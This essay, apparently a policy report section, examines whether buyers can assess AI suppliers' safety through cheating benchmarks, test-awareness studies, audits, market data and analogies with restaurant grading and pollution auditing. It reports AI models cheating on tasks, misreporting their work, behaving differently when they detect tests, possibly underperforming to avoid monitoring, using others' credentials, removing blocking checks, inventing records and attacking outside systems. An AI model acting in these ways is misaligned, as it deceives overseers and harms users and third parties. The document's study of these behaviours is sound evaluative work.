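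The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has also measured similar behaviour with CheatBench, which it introduced in October 2026 to count how often agents take improper shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 per cent for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 per cent for Grok.

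Both testers find much less cheating by Claude than by Grok and at least one Gemini model, but they disagree about OpenAI. Muse Spark had the second-lowest rate on CheatBench, so any OpenAI model tested there must have cheated at least 39 per cent of the time, yet GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's results. The two groups may define cheating differently, or OpenAI may have improved its models in between. OpenAI had a strong reason to do so, because it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly for misreporting its own work.

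Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the tendency to cheat. A customer's instructions can therefore change how often a model cheats, and possibly the ranking.

CheatBench is too new to have much of a record. The Future of Life Institute's Index bases its current-harms grades partly on older academic benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety, which covers robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour. Z.ai and Alibaba are a full letter above Meta on current harms, although Meta beats both overall, and the institute notes that Alibaba did better on the benchmarks than expected. But the reviewers also considered watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use, so the grade reflects more than how a model behaves.

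Safeguards against misuse vary as widely among suppliers as cheating does. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a research non-profit, reports that safeguards on Anthropic and OpenAI models held throughout a standard set of tests, while safeguards on Google and xAI models repeatedly failed the same tests.

### How a good score can mislead

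A supplier can choose which results to publish. Suppose chance variation in a model's score has a standard deviation of about 3 points. A supplier that tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the best result will report a score about 4.6 points too high on average. A rival that tests one version and publishes the result will look less safe, even if its model is equally safe. Independent testers reduce this problem when they choose the models and publish every result.

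Safety scores may also rise with general capability. A model that reads instructions more accurately will make fewer mistakes on most tests, including many labeled as safety tests. Suppose that, across the market, each extra point on a capability test goes with half a point on a safety test. A supplier that scores 20 points higher than its rival on capability should then score 10 points higher on safety. If it scores only 8 points higher, it has done slightly worse than its capability would predict. A customer worried about errors in its own work may still value this lead, whatever its cause. But the lead doesn't show that the supplier has put more effort into safety, or that its model will hold back when a harmful action would help it finish a task.

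Secret questions make a benchmark harder to cheat on, but they don't guarantee that it measures what buyers want. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) studies this with a simulated market. Six suppliers spend money on research, safety and product improvements over 40 rounds, each representing a month. An evaluator scores them on up to 13 benchmarks, and 51 customer groups, along with investors and a regulator, respond. No participant can see the suppliers' true abilities or exactly how much weight each benchmark gives each ability. The simulation has two versions, one that runs on fixed rules and one in which language models make the strategic decisions for suppliers, investors and the regulator.

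The researchers compare each supplier's benchmark score with how well its model serves the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. When all 13 benchmarks go from public to private, the gap between the two shrinks on 10 and widens on 3 in the version with language models, and shrinks on 9 in the rule-based version. This happens because the private questions draw on a slightly different mix of abilities.

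A made-up safety test can show the same effect. Suppose the public questions depend 65 per cent on restraint and 35 per cent on reasoning. A model that scores 50 for restraint and 70 for reasoning then gets 57 on the test. If the secret questions depend equally on both, its score rises to 60, although the model is no safer. In the simulation this happens with a test of clinical reasoning, where suppliers strong in reasoning get credit for medical knowledge they don't have. Dave and colleagues didn't check whether any real benchmark has this flaw, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

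They also ran a small comparison of what happens when evaluators depend on suppliers for money. This dependence raised market concentration in one version of the simulation and lowered it in the other, and one version had only two runs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how paid evaluation affects the number of suppliers.

Even a fair score goes out of date when the model changes. FAR.AI's July results covered Claude Fable 5, and by December Gray Swan was testing Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer can check the version and date on a test report against the product it plans to use, but it can't be sure the supplier has kept the same filters since the test.

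### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says this awareness has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

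The most recent figures come from a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026 and described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The researchers compared six models' results on a safety test of whether an agent respects warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. They also wrote this in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use, mistaking real work for a test.

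Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the usual concern, that a model will behave well when tested and badly afterwards. How a model interpreted the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts in which they identified the purpose correctly, but in 22.8 per cent of those in which they interpreted it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

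Because the size of the error varies, a test can rank suppliers in the wrong order. Suppose supplier A's model respects warnings in 60 per cent of test cases and supplier B's in 50 per cent. If the test understates A's real rate by 10 points and B's by 37, the real rates are 70 and 87 per cent, and B is the safer choice. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases with real ones only approximately, and they studied six models from one company, so their result can't show how much the error varies between suppliers. Still, it makes it hard to trust a modest gap between suppliers' scores when models can recognise that they are being tested.

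Other tests could err in the opposite direction. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model could do this out of reluctance to act dishonestly, because people told it to, or to avoid closer monitoring. The supplier would then underestimate how dangerous the model is. Anthropic also says that its methods for measuring whether models recognise tests are imperfect, so models may recognise them more consistently than researchers believe. Counting written remarks, as Hsu and Arnesen did, misses any model that notices a test but doesn't mention it.

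Making tests more realistic helps, but OpenAI finds that each generation of models gets better at spotting artificial ones. According to Infobae, models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. OpenAI also uses AI agents with a large computing budget to search for bad behaviour. These agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records. Most buyers couldn't carry out a search like that, and outside auditors' ability to do it for them depends on the access suppliers grant.

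### What can a buyer infer from a rank, a wide gap or a failing grade?

A rank is the least informative of the three because it doesn't show how far apart suppliers are. Z.ai and Alibaba have different ranks in the Index despite almost identical scores. A high rank also doesn't mean a supplier is safe enough. Anthropic came first with a C+, and the reviewers called the whole industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

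A failing grade for a company is a good reason to ask it for evidence, and to look elsewhere if it has none. It doesn't mean the company's model will fail on ordinary work, since the grade may reflect missing documents more than bad behaviour. A bad result for a specific model is more direct evidence, but its importance depends on the use. A 94.3 per cent success rate for prompt injection attacks is a very serious problem for a firm whose agent reads email from strangers, and much less of one for a firm that only uses the model to summarise documents its own staff wrote.

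A wide gap between suppliers is most informative when several testers find it by different methods. Grok did badly in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, on CheatBench and in FAR.AI's tests of safeguards, while Claude did well in all three. The model versions differed, but errors are unlikely to have produced such large gaps each time. For 2026 models, this is fairly strong evidence that Claude was less prone to cheating and harder to misuse than Grok. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic or OpenAI should rank higher.

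These rates don't show how often a model would cheat in everyday use, because testers design the scenarios to elicit cheating. If one real task in 1,000 resembled those scenarios, Grok 4.7's 50.9 per cent would mean about five cases of cheating per 10,000 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1 per cent would mean about 0.4. The ratio between them stays above twelve to one, but whether the difference is worth paying for depends on how often the buyer's work resembles the scenarios and how much each case would cost.

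## Do buyers act on safety information when they have it?

Better ratings and tests help buyers only if buyers use them. Researchers can isolate the effect of safety information in experiments by giving it to some people and not others. Market data cover real purchases, but the effect of safety news is harder to isolate there because it usually arrives together with changes in price, capability or politics.

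### An experiment with hidden bad systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small version of Akerlof's market. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin mark looked cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Participants found out straight away whether the answer was right, and earned a small bonus if it was.

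The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems, depending on the group. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. Partial disclosure added a label showing each system's accuracy in testing, either about 65 or about 90 per cent. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, because a system can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. Full disclosure also showed the quality of the data behind each system, so participants could identify the good ones with certainty.

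A participant who saw only accuracy labels could still use them to estimate which systems were good. Write λ now for the share of bad systems in the pool, γ for the chance that a good system has a high-accuracy label, and β for the chance that a bad one does. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(good | high label) = (1 − λ)γ / [(1 − λ)γ + λβ].

Here γ is 1 and β is 1/3. With three bad systems, the chance is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5 per cent.

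| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Chance of a right answer from a system picked at random | Chance of a right answer from a system with a high label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 | 25.0% | 22.5% | 33.8% |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time. Delegating should therefore be the better choice in the first pool with or without labels, in the second only with labels, and in the third only under full disclosure.

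Labels didn't change how often people delegated. Across the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups combined, participants delegated about 60 per cent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 per cent when six were, and 33 per cent when nine were. But labels did improve their choice of system. Participants who saw them got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was about 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance.

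Some of this fading would occur even if everyone used the labels well, because when nine systems are bad, someone who always picks a high label still gets a bad one three times in four. But Erlei and colleagues also find that people used the labels less well as bad systems became more common. In the second pool, participants picked bad systems 15 percentage points more often than they should have. The paper puts the excess in the third pool at 55 points, but this can't be relative to the 75 per cent that a careful reader of the labels would get, since the total would exceed 100. It is therefore unclear how much of the fading comes from confusion. Participants would have done best to stop delegating in that pool, but they still delegated a third of the time.

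Full disclosure had a large effect, but participants still delegated less than they should have. The researchers tested it only in the pool with nine bad systems, with 30 people. These participants could always see which system was right 90 per cent of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and a lingering distrust of AI could each explain why they didn't delegate more, but the experiment doesn't show which did.

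### How far the result carries over to safety

The experiment tested accuracy, and participants saw every mistake immediately. A company whose supplier guards its models badly gets no such feedback. The person choosing also bore all the losses, so the results can't show whether people would give up anything to protect others. The paper warns that if the hidden defects concerned safety or fairness, users might underestimate the risk even with full disclosure.

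Prices were also fixed, so a supplier with a good label couldn't charge more, and one with a bad label couldn't offer a discount to win customers. Participants could rely on the labels because the researchers told them how often bad systems had good ones. Buyers of frontier models rarely know how often a good benchmark score is misleading.

The pool was new in every round, so participants could learn how common bad systems were, but not which ones to avoid. They overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected them.

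A firm choosing among three or four frontier suppliers deals with the same ones repeatedly. If their error rates differed as much as those in the experiment, this repeated contact would make it much easier to tell good systems from bad ones. If a buyer thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad, one wrong answer raises the chance that it is bad to 89 per cent, and two in a row raise it to 99 per cent.

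Repeated dealings help much less with rare failures, which can take tens of thousands of tasks to rule out. In a market with few suppliers, the experiment's results are therefore too pessimistic about ordinary errors, but probably not about the failures that matter most for safety.

### What people say they would pay for

Surveys can ask about features that nobody yet sells separately, but respondents don't spend their own money. Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could choose neither. The plans differed in price and in whether people reviewed conversations, whether the supplier trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

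Because these features varied independently, Zou could estimate how much each one changed people's choices. Dividing that effect by the effect of a one-dollar price increase gives the feature's value in dollars.

| Guarantee | Estimated value per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
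| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| (Lower price) | – | 38% |

Respondents valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they didn't consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, so they took into account how much a leak would matter. But privacy is only one part of safety quality, and it mostly concerns harm to the buyer. The estimates also exclude choices in which people took neither plan, so they describe people who would subscribe to one.

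Users do much less about privacy than their stated concern suggests. More than 80 per cent told Zou they were concerned about how suppliers used their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who knew used about 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleting their history, than those who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. Knowledge may not be the cause, since people who already protect themselves have a reason to read the policy.

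Ignorance of this kind reduces what a supplier can earn from a real improvement. If every user valued a ban on training at $2.97 a month but only 40 per cent knew which suppliers had one, the average user would pay about $1.19 extra for it. If the ban cost a supplier $2 per user each month, the supplier would not offer it, even though its customers would value it at $2.97.

People don't always choose the assistant they trust more. Among respondents who ranked both assistants in each pair, 59 per cent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66 per cent trusted it more than Gemini. Claude was the main assistant for 7 per cent of users, against 58 per cent for ChatGPT. Many people who mainly used another assistant had little experience of Claude. About 76 per cent of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of people who knew of it but didn't use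 it. Using Claude may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

Some studies carry out what participants choose. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether people want a chatbot that flatters and agrees with them, a habit that can lead to bad decisions. After each conversation, participants said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, without knowing which model or instructions they had been given, and some got their choice. If anything, they liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. This is mildly encouraging, because many people worry that competition for users will reward flattery. But users can notice flattery in conversation, unlike a weakly guarded data centre. The result is also consistent with suppliers having already tuned their models to the amount of flattery users like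 best.

Firms' stated priorities look more favourable to safety. In Menlo's 2024 survey, described earlier, security and safety were the most common reason for changing models, narrowly ahead of price. Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe, who has moved clients between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gave TechTarget a more mixed account. He said most users find the leading products about equal, so the decision comes down to cost, risk and the effort of changing how staff work. Risk here includes the chance of backing the wrong supplier, which isn't quite the same as safety.

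### What customers did after the Pentagon dispute

The largest visible movement of customers that anyone has linked to a supplier's principles came at the end of February 2026. The American government had cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower. The table shows day-over-day changes in the United States.

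| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. The number of people removing ChatGPT from their phones rose by 295 per cent on the Saturday. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and 25 per cent on the Saturday, so some of the newcomers paid.

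These observed choices are better evidence than a survey, but percentage changes from a single day can make a small shift look large. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 removes the app on an ordinary day, a 295 per cent rise means about four in 1,000. ChatGPT's daily users were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Estimates also vary between research firms. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) cites one firm's estimate that Claude's downloads grew by 88 per cent on the Saturday, while Sensor Tower's estimate was 51 per cent.

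Claude's popularity was also rising before the dispute came to a head. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026) puts the app at 131st in the US App Store at the end of January. According to 9to5Mac, it reached the top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements highlighting OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. It was sixth by the middle of the week of the dispute and first on the Saturday. The research firm Similarweb, quoted by Invezz, cautioned that political concerns might not be the only reason for the rise. Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, grew by 9 per cent over the same two days, compared with a usual daily average of 2 per cent.

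It is harder to say how much of the response was about safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the downloads as a sign of consumers siding with Anthropic in its standoff with the Pentagon. Some users may have opposed the use of AI in war, or the president, who had attacked the company. Others may simply have heard of Claude for the first time. On 24 February, four days before Claude reached first place, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development. This would have given customers who were tracking its safety policy mixed feelings, but it didn't stop people from joining.

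The limits that Anthropic defended, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, concern harm to other people, so the episode is some evidence that consumers will act on such harm. But these consumers were reacting to a public refusal that anyone could understand from a headline, and they learned nothing from it about how often Claude leaks files or gives dangerous advice.

### Did businesses follow?

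Business spending offers a longer record. Ramp, a company that handles firms' card payments and invoices, measures the share of its American customers that pay each AI supplier. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that Anthropic's share rose from 24.4 to 30.6 per cent in March 2026, while OpenAI's was 35.2 per cent. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that Anthropic took the lead in April, with 34.4 per cent to OpenAI's 32.3.

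The timing fits the idea that businesses rewarded Anthropic, but the longer trend fits it less well. Anthropic's share quadrupled over the year to April, according to VentureBeat (2026), and Ramp's data already showed a record monthly gain in February, though the dispute covered only the last few days of that month. Ramp counts each business once, however much it spends, so the figures don't show how much work businesses moved to Anthropic.

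The government had also labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, which gave firms with public contracts a reason to avoid it. Ramp concludes that businesses "shrugged it off". This suggests that they wanted the product a good deal, and programming is one likely reason. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for 33 per cent of users who do coding tasks, compared with its 7 per cent share overall. The threats to Anthropic's lead that Ramp's economist named in the spring, high costs and worsening service from a shortage of computing power, have little to do with safety.

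A cleaner test would be an event that changed what buyers knew about safety while price, capability and politics stayed the same. The accidents of 2026 come somewhat closer to this. Menlo's figures show that OpenAI's share of enterprise API spending was higher in September than in November 2025, even though its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's share also rose over a period in which it disclosed break-ins by its own models. Both companies released better models in those months, so buyers may have minded the incidents but still found the new products worth buying. The figures rule out a mass departure of customers to other suppliers, but growth could have hidden smaller losses.

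### What happened when restaurants had to show their grades

Restaurant hygiene is a better-measured case of customers suddenly gaining information. Diners can't inspect a kitchen or always tell which meal made them ill. In January 1998, after a hidden-camera television report, Los Angeles County began issuing a letter grade at every inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100. Inspectors had visited for years, but now restaurants had to post the result in the window. Cities within the county could choose when to adopt this rule, and posting was voluntary until they did.

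Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection records to sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Inspections were randomly timed, so some restaurants got their hygiene grades months before others, which provided a comparison group. Before grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to post their grades, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at those with an A and about 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to a typical restaurant with annual sales of $260,000.

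Where restaurants could choose whether to post their hygiene grades, an A raised revenue by only 3.3 per cent, and restaurants with a B or C did about as well as those with an A. In theory, diners should have treated a missing grade as a bad sign. Jin and Leslie suggest that many assumed the restaurant hadn't been inspected yet, because the press had described posting as compulsory.

Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the period, but cleaner kitchens don't explain all of the increase. Scores bunched at exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a small violation so that a restaurant would get an A instead of a B. Inspectors seem to have kept doing this. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, studied Los Angeles inspections from 2014 to 2016, using violations for which the inspector could deduct either two or four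 points. Restaurants close to a higher grade were 28 to 40 per cent more likely to get the smaller deduction. Where the choice of deduction could affect the grade, manipulation probably raised the grade in 27 per cent of inspections.

The best-known result of the original study, a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, is now in doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, expanded the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was already falling from an unusual peak. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had never changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit, and the effect disappeared when they corrected the method.

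In their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that foodborne illness in Los Angeles fell compared with the rest of California. They concede that the fall is clear only in comparison with the centre and north of the state, and isn't significant in comparison with the rest of the south. They suggest that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), two of the critics they were answering, questioned this in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The critics have the stronger case, since an immediate and equally large improvement in places without grades would be surprising.

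Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced letter grades. However, this result comes from comparing two areas over time, and a similar comparison misled researchers in California.

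Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the revenue results, so the finding that diners responded to grades still stands. But diners had an easier task than buyers of AI. They saw a single letter at the door, from a public inspector, about a danger to themselves, and could eat next door instead. Two problems with grading health insurers also apply to AI. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2005), Leslie warned against assuming that grades would work equally well for insurers, because customers want different things from them and the insurers might work to improve their grades instead of their care.

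### Do informed customers already reward safer suppliers?

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that customers who understand the risks would probably choose a demonstrably safer model, all else equal. He expects this especially of large companies, whose directors and insurers have reason to ask about risk before the company signs a contract, because an AI accident could be expensive. He suggests, for example, that business leaders may be slower to adopt Grok than comparable versions of ChatGPT because they worry about Grok's risks. On this view, better information and more suppliers would let the market reward safety without much further help from government.

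Some evidence suggests that buyers do act on safety information. Most of American enterprises' spending on model APIs goes to the suppliers with the best safety grades. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that Claude's rise in the App Store shows a closer match between Anthropic's mission and its market than critics had assumed. The experiment and the restaurant grades also indicate that people respond to information when it is simple and available at the moment of choice. If the leading models are about equally capable, as Greenstein says, safety could decide a purchase fairly often.

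It is hard to tell whether safety information influences buyers, mainly because the companies with the best safety grades also sell some of the most capable models. Buyers who cared only about capability would spend their money in much the same places. Consumer data don't clearly show that people avoid Grok over safety, either. About 20 per cent of the users in Zou's survey had used Grok in the past month, and 1.8 per cent of users made it their main assistant. Meta has a better safety grade, but Meta AI had nearly as many recent users and only 0.6 per cent made it their main assistant.

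Customers reward features that protect them personally, such as privacy, and public stands that they agree with. There is much less evidence that they pay for protection against rare failures, or against harm to strangers that never makes the news. A supplier could therefore profit from the visible features while neglecting these other protections.

Zou proposes comparing people's stated valuations with what they do when a supplier launches a real privacy feature or changes its price. Suppliers could run a similar test for safety by offering randomly chosen customers an extra safeguard on the same model at different prices. The number who bought it at each price would show what customers were willing to pay, with capability and politics held constant.

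## Can independent audits give buyers evidence they can trust?

In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to examine a supplier's claims, systems and practices. Audits could cover much of what ratings and benchmarks leave out. But buyers then have to judge the auditor as well as the supplier, and in this market the supplier usually decides who audits it and what they see.

### What can an auditor see that a public test can't?

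Public testers can examine only the model on sale, while an auditor may also test unreleased and internal versions. The auditor may also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of real use, which is valuable when models can detect tests.

Tests of a public model reveal almost nothing about the supplier's security. Suppose a supplier's filters block every request for help with a cyberattack, but its servers are so badly protected that a thief can copy the model's parameters and run it without the filters. This supplier would get full marks on a public test, and from an auditor who examined only the public product. Thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

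Outsiders can't see how a supplier makes decisions either. A supplier may have a written rule that no model goes on sale until a safety team approves it, but waive it whenever a rival launches something better. An auditor could discover this from release records and staff interviews.

Internal records would also help settle how many accidents a supplier has had. California sued OpenAI in late 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Customers can't check that number, but an auditor with the incident records could. The auditor could also find out what the company counts as an incident and how much use the total covers.

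Many outside assessments are narrower than this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm claims about safety or add evidence for them. Such an evaluation may identify a dangerous model, but it can't show whether managers follow the company's own rules.

### Four levels of assurance

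In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company justifies. At higher levels, the auditor needs more time and access and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
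| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, past incidents, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years, without a break | The parameters of every model, all relevant decisions and staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
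| 4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections | Everything above, plus the computing hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including hidden models | Tricks that nobody has foreseen; hardware altered before delivery |

The researchers recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. Level 4 might one day be necessary to check compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China.

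Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but probably not lies. An auditor at level 1 mostly takes the company's statements at face value. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which doesn't prove that the system can't. An auditor at level 2 gathers its own evidence, but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the areas it examines are typical of the rest.

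Critics of auditing worry that buyers will take "audited" to mean "safe". This is a real danger when the auditor examines only a small sample. If a supplier made 50 release decisions in a year and skipped its own safety check in three of them, an auditor who examined ten decisions at random would have about a 50 per cent chance of missing all three. Examining 25 would cut that chance to about 12 per cent. If the supplier chose the ten, the auditor would probably find none of the skipped checks. Buyers therefore need to know how much the auditor examined and who picked the sample.

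Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the leading suppliers. The researchers' very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. If six companies each spent $5 million a year, the total would be $30 million, less than 0.02 per cent of the $176.8 billion that Menlo estimates enterprises spend on deploying AI. But a small developer might struggle to pay for even a level 1 audit.

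A shortage of skilled people limits audits more than a shortage of money does. Perhaps a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI at specialist organisations and government institutes, too few to audit every developer at the higher levels.

Audits also take time, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Like the slow laboratory trials described earlier, a report on a single model can therefore be out of date by the time it is published. A company's security, release process and incident handling usually change more slowly, so an auditor could examine those once or twice a year and after each major release, with automated monitoring in between. The report could also name the model version and settings it covers, and expire when either changes.

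### Why is it a problem to have only a few clients?

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. An auditor that criticises a client may lose that client, and the loss matters more when there are few others to replace it. If all clients pay the same fee, an auditor with four clients loses a quarter of its revenue when one leaves, while an auditor with 20 loses 5 per cent.

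Auditors also have reputations to protect, and a simple calculation shows how the two pressures compare. Suppose each of *n* clients is worth the same profit, an honest but critical report loses that client with probability *q*, and a falsely favourable report comes to light with probability *d*. If every client leaves an auditor caught flattering one of them, honesty costs the auditor *q* clients on average and flattery costs it *dn*. Honesty therefore pays when

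*n* > *q*/*d*.

If a critical report has a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, and a false one has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed and driving away every client, an auditor needs more than ten clients before honesty is more profitable. With four clients, the chance of exposure would have to be above 12.5 per cent. Both thresholds would be higher if some clients stayed after an exposure, and a careless supplier might prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

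Credit ratings provide some evidence of this effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one of which charged the companies it rated. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Financial auditing standards often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. A specialist in frontier AI would struggle to meet that standard. Six companies have signed the White House's voluntary safety accord. An auditor that worked only for those six, at equal fees, would get about 17 per cent of its revenue from each. It could lower that share by also auditing less advanced AI companies. Selling consulting services to the same six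 suppliers would make the conflict worse.

Even an auditor that takes no money from suppliers needs their permission to see the next model. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access roughly at level 1. It received the finished model, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a list of questions about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post, and readers can't tell whether that review changed anything.

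### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. They ran the experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator.

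The system already had several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw if they filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

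The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.

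In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both systems so the researchers could measure how often auditors falsely reported that a plant met the legal limits.

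| Near the end of the second year | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
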